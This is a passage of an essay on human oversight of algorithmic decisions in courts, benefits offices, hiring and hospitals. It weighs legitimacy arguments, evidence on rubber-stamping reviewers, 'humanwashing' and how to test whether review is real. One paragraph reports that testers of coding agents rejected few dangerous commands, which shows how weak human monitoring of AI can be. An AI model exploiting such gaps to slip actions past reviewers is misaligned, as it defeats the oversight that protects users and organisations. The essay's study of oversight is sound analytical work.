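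The tools are not always better than the judges, either. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations about 70 per cent of the time and made about as many errors as judges who did not see it. In a separate comparison, researchers on the trial found that the recommendations would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did by themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on court decisions.

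### What the successful pairs had in common

In Los Angeles and Allegheny County, reviewers could check the software's output against another source of information. The law students could open the creditor's own documents. The hotline staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records in the database, which were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake has only the text, which the software has already analysed.

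Extra information was not enough for most of the bail judges, who also needed to know which facts were worth acting on. This is hard to learn from bail decisions because judges get no feedback on the people they jail. Walter describes an experiment in which people made better decisions when they received feedback on earlier ones. Explaining how the software was biased helped more of them notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average.

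Dividing the work sensibly also seems to help. The assistant in Los Angeles searched 55 pages and left the student to confirm a quotation, which is much quicker than finding it. The software in MASAI directed the radiologists' attention to the images that most needed it, much as the benefits office had its officer check only refusals. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2024, the human and the AI each did the whole task, and then the human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though this does not prove that it caused them.

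The hotline staff had learned to assess families before the score existed, which gave them another advantage that may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they then worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the decline.

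The Los Angeles result may not last either. Pairs usually lose accuracy when the machine is better than the unaided human, as the assistant was on every requirement, and the citations are probably part of the reason this pair did not. But if a newer model made two errors in 100 answers instead of seven, students who caught half of them and still changed three right answers to wrong ones would make the results worse.

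### Compared with what?

Where Article 22 of the GDPR rules out a decision by software alone, the main alternative to a person using the software is a person without it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this comparison is useful when full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. On average, people perform clearly better with the software than without it.

The comparison should use the person who would actually do the job. Critics of automated measurement sometimes imagine a judge with a full file and plenty of time. The law students who established the correct answers for the Los Angeles audit were closer to that ideal. They spent 14.1 minutes on each case, and three of them reviewed every one. Giving each of 30,000 requests a single review of that length would take the court about 7,000 hours a year, compared with 2,000 at four minutes each. The court that people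 in debt actually face approved all six sampled requests that had major defects.

But an organisation partly chooses how hurried its reviews are, and it could make any software look good by comparing it with staff given too little time. Even the students without the assistant rejected eight of the 11 requests that should have failed outright. They had ten minutes and an explicit checklist, which the court's staff do not routinely use. The court could introduce a checklist without buying AI, so both groups should have one in a fair test of the assistant.

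What the organisation does with the time it saves also matters. If reviews became a quarter faster, the court could employ fewer attorneys and leave the rest as rushed as before, or keep them all and have them check more. Worledge and colleagues report that several of the court's judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay evidence, which would lengthen each manual review.

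## Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

An applicant can accept that the office was probably right to refuse her and still object to how it decided. She might say that nobody considered her circumstances, or that she has nobody to ask for reasons. If the rules exist partly to meet such objections, premise 4 is false whenever the human decision fails to meet them, even if the office makes very few mistakes.

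### Attention to the particular case

Binns argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. As a reason for a human decision, this assumes that people have a claim to individual justice when an authority decides something important about them. It also assumes that software cannot provide it, because a system that learns from past cases treats a new applicant as another example of a type. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects on similar grounds to predictive algorithms in court, because their authority comes from what is true of populations, while the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

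Suppose a benefit has a savings limit of €6,000, and an applicant has €9,000 in her account because relatives sent her money for her brother's funeral. The form records only her balance. An officer who reads her covering letter can see why the money might not count, even without having seen such a case before.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq doubts that this separates people from machines. Designers can give software facts about the individual, and people generalise too. The officer believes the letter partly because she knows how families usually pay for funerals. Governments also make everyone wear seat belts because of what happens to drivers in general, so it is unclear why evidence about groups should be unacceptable in bail or parole predictions.

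Huq does find one real difference, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90 per cent of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue would have noticed if the screen had been red. The owner, who is out and believes the screen is blue because of the odds, would have believed this whatever the colour. An office is in the owner's position if it penalises a claimant for fraud because 90 per cent of people like her are fraudulent, since it would have penalised her even if she had been honest.

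Huq accepts that such penalties do not deter fraud, but he regards deterrence as the state's concern and not the claimant's. That seems hasty, because the claimant has her own reason to object to a penalty she could not have avoided by being honest. But he also points out that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, not to establish what someone has done.

The disagreement narrows further because Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. Binns's argument is strong when the law lets an office pay people who would otherwise suffer hardship, because somebody has to judge what counts as hardship. But if the law entitles everyone with an income below €1,500 to a payment, it already specifies which facts matter. An applicant may still need someone to correct a wrong figure, but she has little need for a fresh judgement of her merits.

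### Judges who could be judged

The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue from role reversal that people who judge others should be open to the same judgement themselves. An officer who refuses someone housing benefit may need it herself one day, whereas software never will. The argument presumably rests on the idea that if citizens are equals, nobody should hold a power over others from which they are themselves exempt, as a machine always is.

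One objection is that many human judges will, in practice, never be subject to the kind of decisions they make. A judge on a high salary will probably never apply for housing benefit, while some of the officials who choose the software may well have to.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas defends a related value, reciprocity, that avoids this difficulty. He means that officials and citizens both use their reason to follow the same law, and both answer to it. In a trial, the parties argue that they followed the law, and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered their arguments. A wealthy judge can do this as well as a poor one. Tasioulas thinks software cannot, because it does not choose to be guided by the law.

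Reciprocity no longer requires that judges could face the same judgement themselves, so it supports an exchange of reasons more than role reversal. Whether the judge could face the same judgement seems to matter most when a decision condemns someone, as a criminal conviction does. Few people would object to software calculating their pension on the ground that it could never be subject to the same decision.

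### Reasons from someone who answers for them

Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace appeal judges, so his argument is about machines that decide alone. It has roughly four steps:

1. The law respects people's ability to reason for themselves only if officials apply the rules that people had a chance to follow.
2. An official fully does this only if those rules are what led her to the decision, and she can give them as her reasons.
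3. She must also commit herself to the decision and answer for it to the person affected.
4. Present-day AI cannot do all of this.

On this view, a decision must be based on reasons that justify it, even if the result is correct. Tasioulas describes Lex Machina, software that apparently predicts the outcome of US patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. The name of a litigant's law firm might help predict that she will lose, but it does not justify ruling against her. Another program could write a sound legal justification afterwards, but that justification would not have produced the decision.

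Software that followed explicit legal rules might solve this problem. Tasioulas thinks it would still not be answerable, because it cannot consider whether to commit itself to the law. The people who designed and bought it can answer for using it, but they did not make each decision themselves and may not have foreseen it.

The law professor Eugene Volokh rejects this concern with process. Tasioulas reports that Volokh would accept AI judges if their opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did. Human judges' stated reasons can be misleading too. Chomanski (2022) cites a review of research in which judges setting bail said they had considered defendants' ties to the community, but in fact followed the prosecutors' recommendations.

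Tasioulas replies that genuine reasons are at least possible when a human judges. That possibility is little help to a defendant whose judge copied the prosecutor, but the court could make genuine reasons more likely by allowing more time for each case, or by having the judge write down her reasons before she sees the recommendation.

Judges sometimes know all the facts and are still uncertain what they ought to do. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that if they respond to this uncertainty rationally, the reasons they publish will generally not match how they decided. More time would not solve this problem.

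For example, an officer might think it 60 per cent likely that a gift from an applicant's parents should count as income, and that the applicant should therefore be refused. She may still sensibly pay, because wrongly paying would cost the office €400, while wrongly refusing would mean that a family would lose its home. She will probably write in her letter that the gift does not count as income, although she thinks it more likely that it does.

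Cox concludes that requiring explanations to match the real process does not favour human judges, even honest ones. This weakens step 2 of Tasioulas's argument but leaves step 3 mostly intact. The officer can still defend her caution if asked, and she could have mentioned it in the letter.

### Rule by algorithms that citizens cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about government in which algorithms collect and organise the information that officials use. This includes arrangements in which a person makes the final decision. Chomanski reconstructs an argument from it that runs, slightly shortened, as follows:

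1. Algocracy relies on algorithms, and algorithms are opaque.
2. People cannot understand an opaque procedure or take an informed part in it.
3. A government's decisions are legitimate only if people can do both.
4. So algocracy undermines legitimacy.

Danaher does not seem to endorse the whole argument. Chomanski proposes a weaker third premise: if people cannot understand a decision or take part in it, this is a reason to think it less legitimate, but other considerations may outweigh that reason.

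Even the weaker premise requires more than publishing the code. Chomanski imagines a city that must consult its residents before changing a law but holds the meeting somewhere they can reach only by helicopter. Anyone may attend, but most people cannot afford the trip. Learning to understand an algorithm is also expensive, and poor people, whom governments often target with these systems, can least afford it.

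Chomanski replies to Danaher with a series of stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. She is biased and tends to be harsher when she is hungry. She then takes advice from a sage who never explains her opinions, and independent auditors find that Oona has become more accurate. Chomanski thinks people should welcome the sage. Next, Oona develops an instinct that she cannot put into words and becomes more accurate still, and he thinks people should welcome that too.

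In the last story, the auditors find that the sage would do better alone than with Oona, so Oona defers to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski assumes that Oona is then exactly as accurate as she was when she relied on her instinct. He argues that people who would accept verdicts from an instinct Oona cannot explain should also accept them from a sage who does not explain herself, and perhaps from software.

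However, he overlooks a difference between the last two stories. When Oona follows her instinct, she has considered the defendant's case and can answer for her verdict, even if she cannot fully explain it, whereas when she defers, she is putting her name to someone else's verdict. The stories are therefore a stronger objection to Danaher's demand for transparency than to Tasioulas's demand for someone answerable. They also depend on the auditors, and few benefits offices have any.

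Chomanski adds that voters have little to lose from algocracy, because most of them already know little about how governments decide. Not learning is rational for them, since one vote rarely changes anything. This argument is less convincing for someone whose own application has failed, because she has a strong incentive to find out why and needs to understand only one decision.

### A right to a better decision

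Huq considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision and rejects them all. One is accuracy, but he thinks software often does better than people. The others are the interests of the person affected, how the state acts, and the wider effects on society.

People may want to take part in a decision for the sake of their dignity. Huq replies that a machine may protect dignity better. A welfare applicant has to let a powerful stranger examine her failings, and the stranger may simply dislike her. Software may spare her this. The point is a good one, but his evidence is thin, since it includes users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. An office could let applicants choose between a person and software. Huq also concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the view that the law's moral claim on citizens depends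 on letting them take part.

People may also want a human decision so that they can supply facts the software lacks. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq asks what would happen if everyone had a right to such a review. The software would have been right to refuse some of the people who appealed, and the reviewer could not always tell them from people like Taylor.

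Suppose software refuses 200 people, 30 of them wrongly. Twenty of those 30 appeal, and so do 60 of the 170 who were rightly refused. If the reviewer accepts 16 of the 20 valid appeals and six of the 60 invalid ones, she corrects ten more errors than she makes. If she accepts 20 of the invalid ones instead, she makes four more errors than she corrects. In both cases, ten people who were wrongly refused never appeal, perhaps because they have the least time or education.

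Huq would therefore spend the money on audits and better data, which could help all 30. He says the important question is whether the system that classified Taylor is flawed, not whether it made an error in her case. This is reasonable advice on where to spend money, but a poor answer to Taylor. Once she has shown the office its mistake, she has a claim to have it corrected, however good the system is on average.

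One argument for a human decision is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq answers that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that designers have reasons for how they build software. But a designer's reason for including savings in a model does not explain to an applicant why her brother's funeral money should count as savings.

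Huq accepts that having to involve a human can slow the state down. If software makes penalties almost free to impose, a government may impose more of them. But he doubts that scattered individuals could use a personal right to restrain a powerful state. He tentatively suggests replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from software that uses sound data, meets the industry's usual standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

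In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's analysis and argues that people should have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He notes that some people wait years for an official decision and might prefer an automated one. eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who use this service are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision in at least some cases.

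Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people judge machines more harshly than they judge one another, and suffer for it. In some studies, patients preferred a human provider even when told that the machine was more effective. Arizona's governor stopped Uber's self-driving programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Phoenix, although human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads in 2018. A fair comparison would account for distance driven, because a small test fleet that causes only one death could still be more dangerous per mile. But Woods is right that preferring a human decision does not justify it. Someone who wants one should be able to say what she would gain from it.

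Human decisions also have a legitimacy problem. Tasioulas cites a study of US asylum applications that went to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. An applicant who drew the stricter judge might have received full attention and careful reasons, and still had good reason to complain that her future depended on the draw. If one program had decided every case, it would have treated identical applications the same way.

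Cox doubts that anyone can simply ask for the better decision, because this assumes that designers know what "better" means. They usually have to choose an objective and build it in. Suppose they think a benefits office should probably consider only need, and that two payment plans meet need equally well. If past contributions matter too, as a rival view holds, plan A is clearly better. An officer who took both views seriously would choose A, since it cannot be worse and may be better. Software that ranked plans only by need might select plan B, and would take no account of how serious that mistake would be if the rival view were right. Designers could make the software weigh both views, but they would have to choose the weights.

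### Three offices with identical results

Three hypothetical benefits offices each receive the same 1,000 applications. After any appeals, all three have refused the same 200 people, paid the other 800 and made the same 50 mistakes. In the automated office, software decides, and anyone it refuses can appeal to a human, who reads the file and gives reasons. In the signing office, an employee approves every software output without reading the file, and there is no appeal. In the reading office, an officer sees the software's score, reads every file, decides and writes her reasons.

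| What the argument asks for | Automated office | Signing office | Reading office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the particular case | For those who appeal | No | Yes |
| A judge open to the same judgement | For those who appeal | In name only | Yes |
| Reasons from someone answerable | For those who appeal | No | Yes |
| A procedure that people can follow | If it explains the software | No | If it explains how the score was used |
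| The better decision, at equal accuracy | Cheap, with staff needed for appeals | Cheapest, but no way to correct an error | Most expensive |

The legitimacy arguments favour the reading office, although Danaher's does so only if the officer explains the score or gives reasons that don't depend on it. If the officer writes "high risk score" as her reason, the applicant learns no more than she would have from the software.

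If the results are identical, Huq and Coglianese have little reason to prefer the reading office, since it costs more. At half an hour per file, the reading office needs 500 hours for 1,000 applications, while the automated office needs 40 hours if 80 people appeal. Woods would presumably want a reason to pay for the additional 460 hours.

None of the legitimacy arguments supports the signing office. The employee has not read the case, so her signature gives it no attention. Role reversal is not satisfied either. The employee is a citizen who may one day need the benefit, but her exposure to the same treatment cannot affect a judgement she did not make. The software made that judgement, and it can never be subject to one like it.

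The employee's name on the letter makes her look answerable. She can answer for signing a letter she did not read, and her employer could discipline her for it. But she cannot give the applicant a reason for the refusal, because she had none except that the software recommended it. If she found a plausible reason after a complaint, it would be the kind of justification Tasioulas rejects, because it would have played no part in the decision.

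An office where an officer only signs the software's decisions may be worse than one that openly automates everything. An applicant who knows that software refused her can ask how it works. If she believes that an officer considered her case, she may instead argue about her circumstances with someone who knows nothing about them. A proper appeal would greatly improve the office, but the legitimacy would come from the appeal and not from the signature.

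The automated office is more legitimate than its name suggests, as long as people can use the appeal in practice. But as with appeals generally, they have to notice a mistake and be able to contest it. Someone who has just lost her job may manage this, while someone with severe depression may not, so their chances of a hearing would be very different even though they have the same formal right to appeal.

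### How many mistakes is legitimacy worth?

Now suppose the reading office becomes slightly less accurate. Its officers wrongly refuse ten people whom the automated office would have paid, so it refuses 210. The automated office is clearly more efficient. The reading office gives all 210 people attention and reasons, but it refused ten of them only because its officers made mistakes.

One way to judge the exchange is to compare the harm of a wrongful refusal with the value of a reasoned decision to each person refused. Ten extra wrongful refusals among 210 are justified only if a reasoned decision is worth at least a twenty-first as much as avoiding a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal does €600 of harm, a reasoned decision must be worth about €29 to each person refused. Many people might think being heard is worth that much. If the officers wrongly refused 100 extra people instead of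 ten, for a total of 300 refusals, a reasoned decision would have to be worth €200 to each. An explanation seems unlikely to be worth that much to people who need the €600.

Nobody knows the true value, and it probably differs from person to person. Some philosophers would also refuse to weigh respect against other goods. But anyone who rejects all such comparisons must either accept any number of wrongful refusals for the sake of a human decision or accept no extra ones at all. Tasioulas instead thinks the values he describes must be weighed against accuracy and cost, and that the balance will differ from one kind of decision to another.

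The loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because reasons help people find mistakes. If an officer writes that she refused an applicant for having €9,000 in savings, the applicant can reply that the money was for a funeral. An applicant who received only a score would have no stated reason to contest. If five of the ten extra errors are corrected in this way, only five remain.

An office could also avoid much of the conflict by having an officer check only the proposed refusals, because she could not then add any wrong refusals. In the example, this would take 100 hours instead of 500. Refused applicants, who have the strongest claim to reasons, would get them, and applicants who are paid rarely ask for any.

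For some decisions, even a small loss of accuracy would be too much. A woman having a mammogram wants the radiologist to find any cancer, and she has nothing to explain or argue about the image. She has a much stronger claim to a conversation about treatment, because the right choice there depends partly on what she values. A clinic could let software read the image and have a doctor discuss treatment with her, without losing any accuracy.

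Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using highly effective software that identified defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes far less often. The residents may have had good reason to distrust their officials. But decisions about pipes don't involve hearing a person explain their circumstances, and the city could have published its reasons for the order of the digging while still using the software. The return to human decisions therefore gave people very little that they could not have had with a smaller loss of accuracy.

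Legitimacy can justify accepting more errors from a human decision-maker when a decision blames someone or depends on contested values. If a school is considering expelling a pupil, hearing her explanation is part of treating her fairly, even if a model could predict slightly better than the head teacher which pupils will misbehave again. A head teacher who gives the pupil another chance may also be pursuing an aim that the model does not measure, as some judges do when they override risk scores.

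It also matters who suffers from the mistakes. A benefits applicant could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of a wrong refusal in return for a proper hearing, because she would both bear the risk and receive the hearing. In a child protection case, the parents receive most of the hearing, but if an officer wrongly believes them, the child suffers. The parents still deserve a fair chance to speak, but that cannot justify leaving more children in danger.

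## When a human's presence reassures without protecting

A refused applicant may accept the decision because the letter carries an officer's name, even though the officer never opened her file. Surveys and experiments can measure this perceived legitimacy, but not whether the office did anything to deserve it.

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that people can think a decision just even when it goes against them. They may consider whether the procedure was sound and the outcomes fair, whether the decision-maker respected them, and whether the explanation was candid. An applicant can judge whether a letter is polite and clear, but she usually has to guess what happened before someone sent it.

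In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of two hospitals that plan treatment with the same software. One follows the plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. Patients may trust the second hospital more because they assume that the doctors can catch mistakes, explain the plans and answer for them. If the doctors can do none of this, the extra trust is unwarranted.

### What job seekers choose

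Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 US job seekers online. Each chose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems, picking the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether they offered each of four other features. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices because the features vary independently.

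| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
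| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Adding a human therefore affected choices about as much as sparing 20 of every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection.

Wang and colleagues' respondents did not value an appeal more when errors were more common, as they should have if they valued it only for correcting errors. The researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points for the appeal and the human option, and of more than five for the audit, as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent. If anything, respondents valued human involvement less at the highest error rate. This suggests that people value procedure partly for its own sake, but respondents may instead have doubted that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated.

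When the AI screens first, the human never sees the applications it rejects. Yet respondents gave the human decision-maker nearly full credit whether the AI screened applications or only made suggestions. They preferred suggestions by only three points, and this preference did not grow as the software wrongly rejected more people.

The experiment does not show that people trust a nominal reviewer as much as a real one. Respondents learned who decided but not how carefully, so they may have imagined a diligent recruiter, but real applicants seldom learn much more. An employer also cannot infer trust from the number of applications. On a five-point scale, respondents' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring averaged 2.85.

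### Where the findings conflict

Other research is less consistent. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 14 of which compared the perceived fairness of human and algorithmic decisions. In one, 54 per cent of respondents thought AI would decide more fairly and 33 per cent thought a human would. People also rated algorithms as fairer in a study of university admissions. In several studies of hiring and criminal justice, they preferred humans, mainly because they believed software ignores context. Other studies found no significant difference.

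The results also conflict for decisions made by humans and algorithms together. One study found that people considered this combination fairest for complex decisions. In another, human oversight made algorithmic personnel decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. A third varied how much humans took part in developing and using an algorithm, and found no significant effect.

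Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks, since people tend to prefer software for simple decisions and humans for those that call for judgement. It can also matter who the humans are. In a US study of policing, black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt their group lacked representation among the human decision-makers. The evidence is also limited, because Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for measuring this kind of fairness and most of the studies took place in the United States.

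Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment on loans in which adding a human supervisor did not affect perceived fairness. They suggest that their own result differs partly because the human in their study decided instead of supervising. If so, an organisation would gain more trust by saying that a person decides than that a person supervises, even though a trained supervisor may protect applicants better than an officer who signs everything. Organisations that claim human involvement already tend to say that a person decides.

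### More willing users, less accurate decisions

People who use algorithms also seem to like having a human in control. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how well US high school students had done in a maths test. For each set of five students, participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

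Participants who could not adjust the recommendation chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model seven percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their average error was slightly higher, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. The increase in use reflects only a preference for the model over the other source of advice, because participants could not choose to work without advice.

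These participants adjusted 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they adjusted 60 per cent of those with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones than to the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". That may be a little harsh, because participants had only the same nine facts about each student as the model. The largest errors presumably concerned students who did much better or worse than those facts suggested. An officer who can open a file that the software did not use has a better chance of noticing something unusual.

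### Green's two flaws

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments have written this kind of reassurance into their rules. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The documents are not a random sample, since ten concern controversial US risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare.

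The first flaw is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Giving reviewers real discretion often does not help either. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

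In Green's view, policies that demand "meaningful" input do no better. They expect reviewers to be free to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to avoid relying on it. In his reading of the research, these conditions are either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to meet. He adds that checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Agencies that buy software because it predicts better than their staff still rely on those staff to find its mistakes.

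"Cannot" is too strong in some cases. Green himself mentions the Allegheny County hotline staff, who caught many wrong scores, and the later Los Angeles experiment with law students is another encouraging example. But he is right that an agency should test its reviewers rather than assume they will succeed.

The second flaw follows from the first, because oversight that fails makes faulty systems look safe if people believe it works. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

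Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it. If it is allowed to, a faulty score could still affect someone's sentence despite the judge's discretion. He thinks the court should have examined the quality of COMPAS and asked whether an algorithm should influence sentences at all.

Green seems to go too far in his broader conclusion that there is little basis for allowing a tool with human oversight if it would be unacceptable without it. A reviewer can make an unreliable tool useful if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Green also relies on examples to argue for the second flaw and does not measure how often oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems. But part of his argument would hold even if reviewers were perfect. They could correct false matches by police facial recognition, but they could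 not answer people who object to the surveillance itself. Those people might find it harder to be heard if there were fewer visible mistakes.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Oversight can also move blame away from the people who chose the system. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not decided to use such an unreliable system.

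*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear power plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was still full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, and early news coverage focused on human error.

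Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that the blame fell on them even though designers had left out the indicator and managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters. Her cases are famous accidents, so they cannot show how often this happens in ordinary offices. But an officer with four minutes per case and no file is in a similar position. If an applicant blames the officer for a wrongful refusal, the manager who set the time limit may escape criticism.

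An employer need not plan this. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, argues that oversight rules work as a tool for managers, who have to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. A reviewer who makes the process look compliant and takes the blame is useful to managers even if she rarely changes a decision.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues call misleading talk of a human in the loop "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. They blame the word "loop" for some of the confusion. With a remotely controlled robot, sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping her informed. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when she only receives information.

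They recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If the human has no evident effect, they say, the description is probably humanwashing. The question is useful, but a missing answer does not prove deception, because a careful office may never have recorded what its reviewers change.

### Who would pay for a real reviewer?

A benefits office that makes 10,000 decisions a year needs 5,000 hours of staff time if an officer spends half an hour reviewing each file, and about 83 hours if she spends 30 seconds signing each one. Either way, the office can tell applicants in writing that an officer decided their claim. The real review takes over 4,900 more hours a year, which costs about €197,000 at €40 an hour. If applicants trust the letter equally in both cases, the extra spending earns the office no additional trust.

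The office may still want a real reviewer because it cares about accuracy, or because its staff would refuse to sign unread files. The law gives it another reason, but only if someone is likely to discover a sham review. With a 2 per cent chance of discovery each year, the penalty would have to be nearly €10 million for its expected cost to exceed the saving.

This concern depends on a nominal reviewer raising trust as much as a real one, which none of these experiments tested directly. Some evidence suggests that people would care about the difference if they could see it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out. But they also cite research in which being heard made a procedure seem fairer even when it was too late to affect the decision. A hearing that cannot change a refusal might therefore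 still make an applicant feel better about it.

So an office cannot defend premise 4 with a survey showing that applicants trust its human decisions, because applicants might give the same answers even if the officer had read nothing.

### Someone to challenge

One reply is that even a nominal decision-maker gives the affected person someone to challenge. An applicant can write to a named officer, complain about her or ask a court to question her. The litigation against Uber partly supports this, because drivers could contest the company's claim that specialists had investigated each case, but only by going to court.

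Job seekers seem to want a way to challenge decisions, since human re-review made them 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system. But they valued it separately from having a human decide. Wang and colleagues point out that a nominal human in the loop gives applicants no way to challenge a decision. Re-review increased the chance of choosing a system by about 2.5 points more when a human already took part in the decision, but this difference was not significant in a second statistical model. So there is little evidence that a human decision-maker makes an appeal more valuable to applicants.

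The name can even mislead people. In-Mind warns that if a doctor has no authority to change the software's decisions, patients will overestimate their chances of contesting them. By Elish's argument, the named person may also be the wrong target, because the officer cannot change the threshold or the time limit. Access to someone who can change the result helps the applicant, and an office that automates its first decisions can provide that too.

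### Can weak review deter the worst uses?

The evidence is mixed for another reply, that weak review is better than none because it stops the most harmful outputs. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, testers rejected only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Sele and Chugunova's participants were less likely to correct the largest errors than the smaller ones. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in which incorrect algorithmic support affected people's judgements of defendants, so a weak reviewer may also adopt the error she is meant to stop.

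Even a reviewer who catches some severe errors may not reduce the total if her presence encourages the organisation to use the software more. If she catches a share c of them and use grows by a share g, the number that get through changes by a factor of (1 + g) × (1 − c). It falls only if

g < c / (1 − c)

If she catches 13.6 per cent of such errors, a rise of about 16 per cent in use cancels the benefit, assuming the additional cases would otherwise have had none. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting people adjust the model's recommendations increased its use by about 11 per cent. A government deciding whether to buy software might react much more strongly or not at all.

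Weak review might also deter managers from adopting a harmful system, because employees who have to sign its decisions could refuse or talk to journalists. Former Cigna employees did talk to ProPublica, so review that fails to protect patients can still produce witnesses, but the risk of exposure did not stop Cigna from denying claims in batches. *Loomis* is also evidence against deterrence, because the court accepted a tool it had doubts about on the understanding that judges would use their discretion.

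None of these researchers measured deterrence, which would be hard to do. They would have to count the systems that organisations abandoned because staff would not sign the results, and organisations have little reason to publish those cases.

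## How an organisation could show that its human review is real

Organisations seldom publish what their reviewers achieve, but some will have to prove it to a regulator, and others may want to know for themselves. Both need evidence that would look different if the reviewers approved everything out of habit.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a dilemma in choosing between checklists and tests of human review. A checklist takes little effort, but an office could tick every box while its officers read nothing. Testing the officers on cases would expose this, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies, and the results from one office may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since the software and the staff both change.

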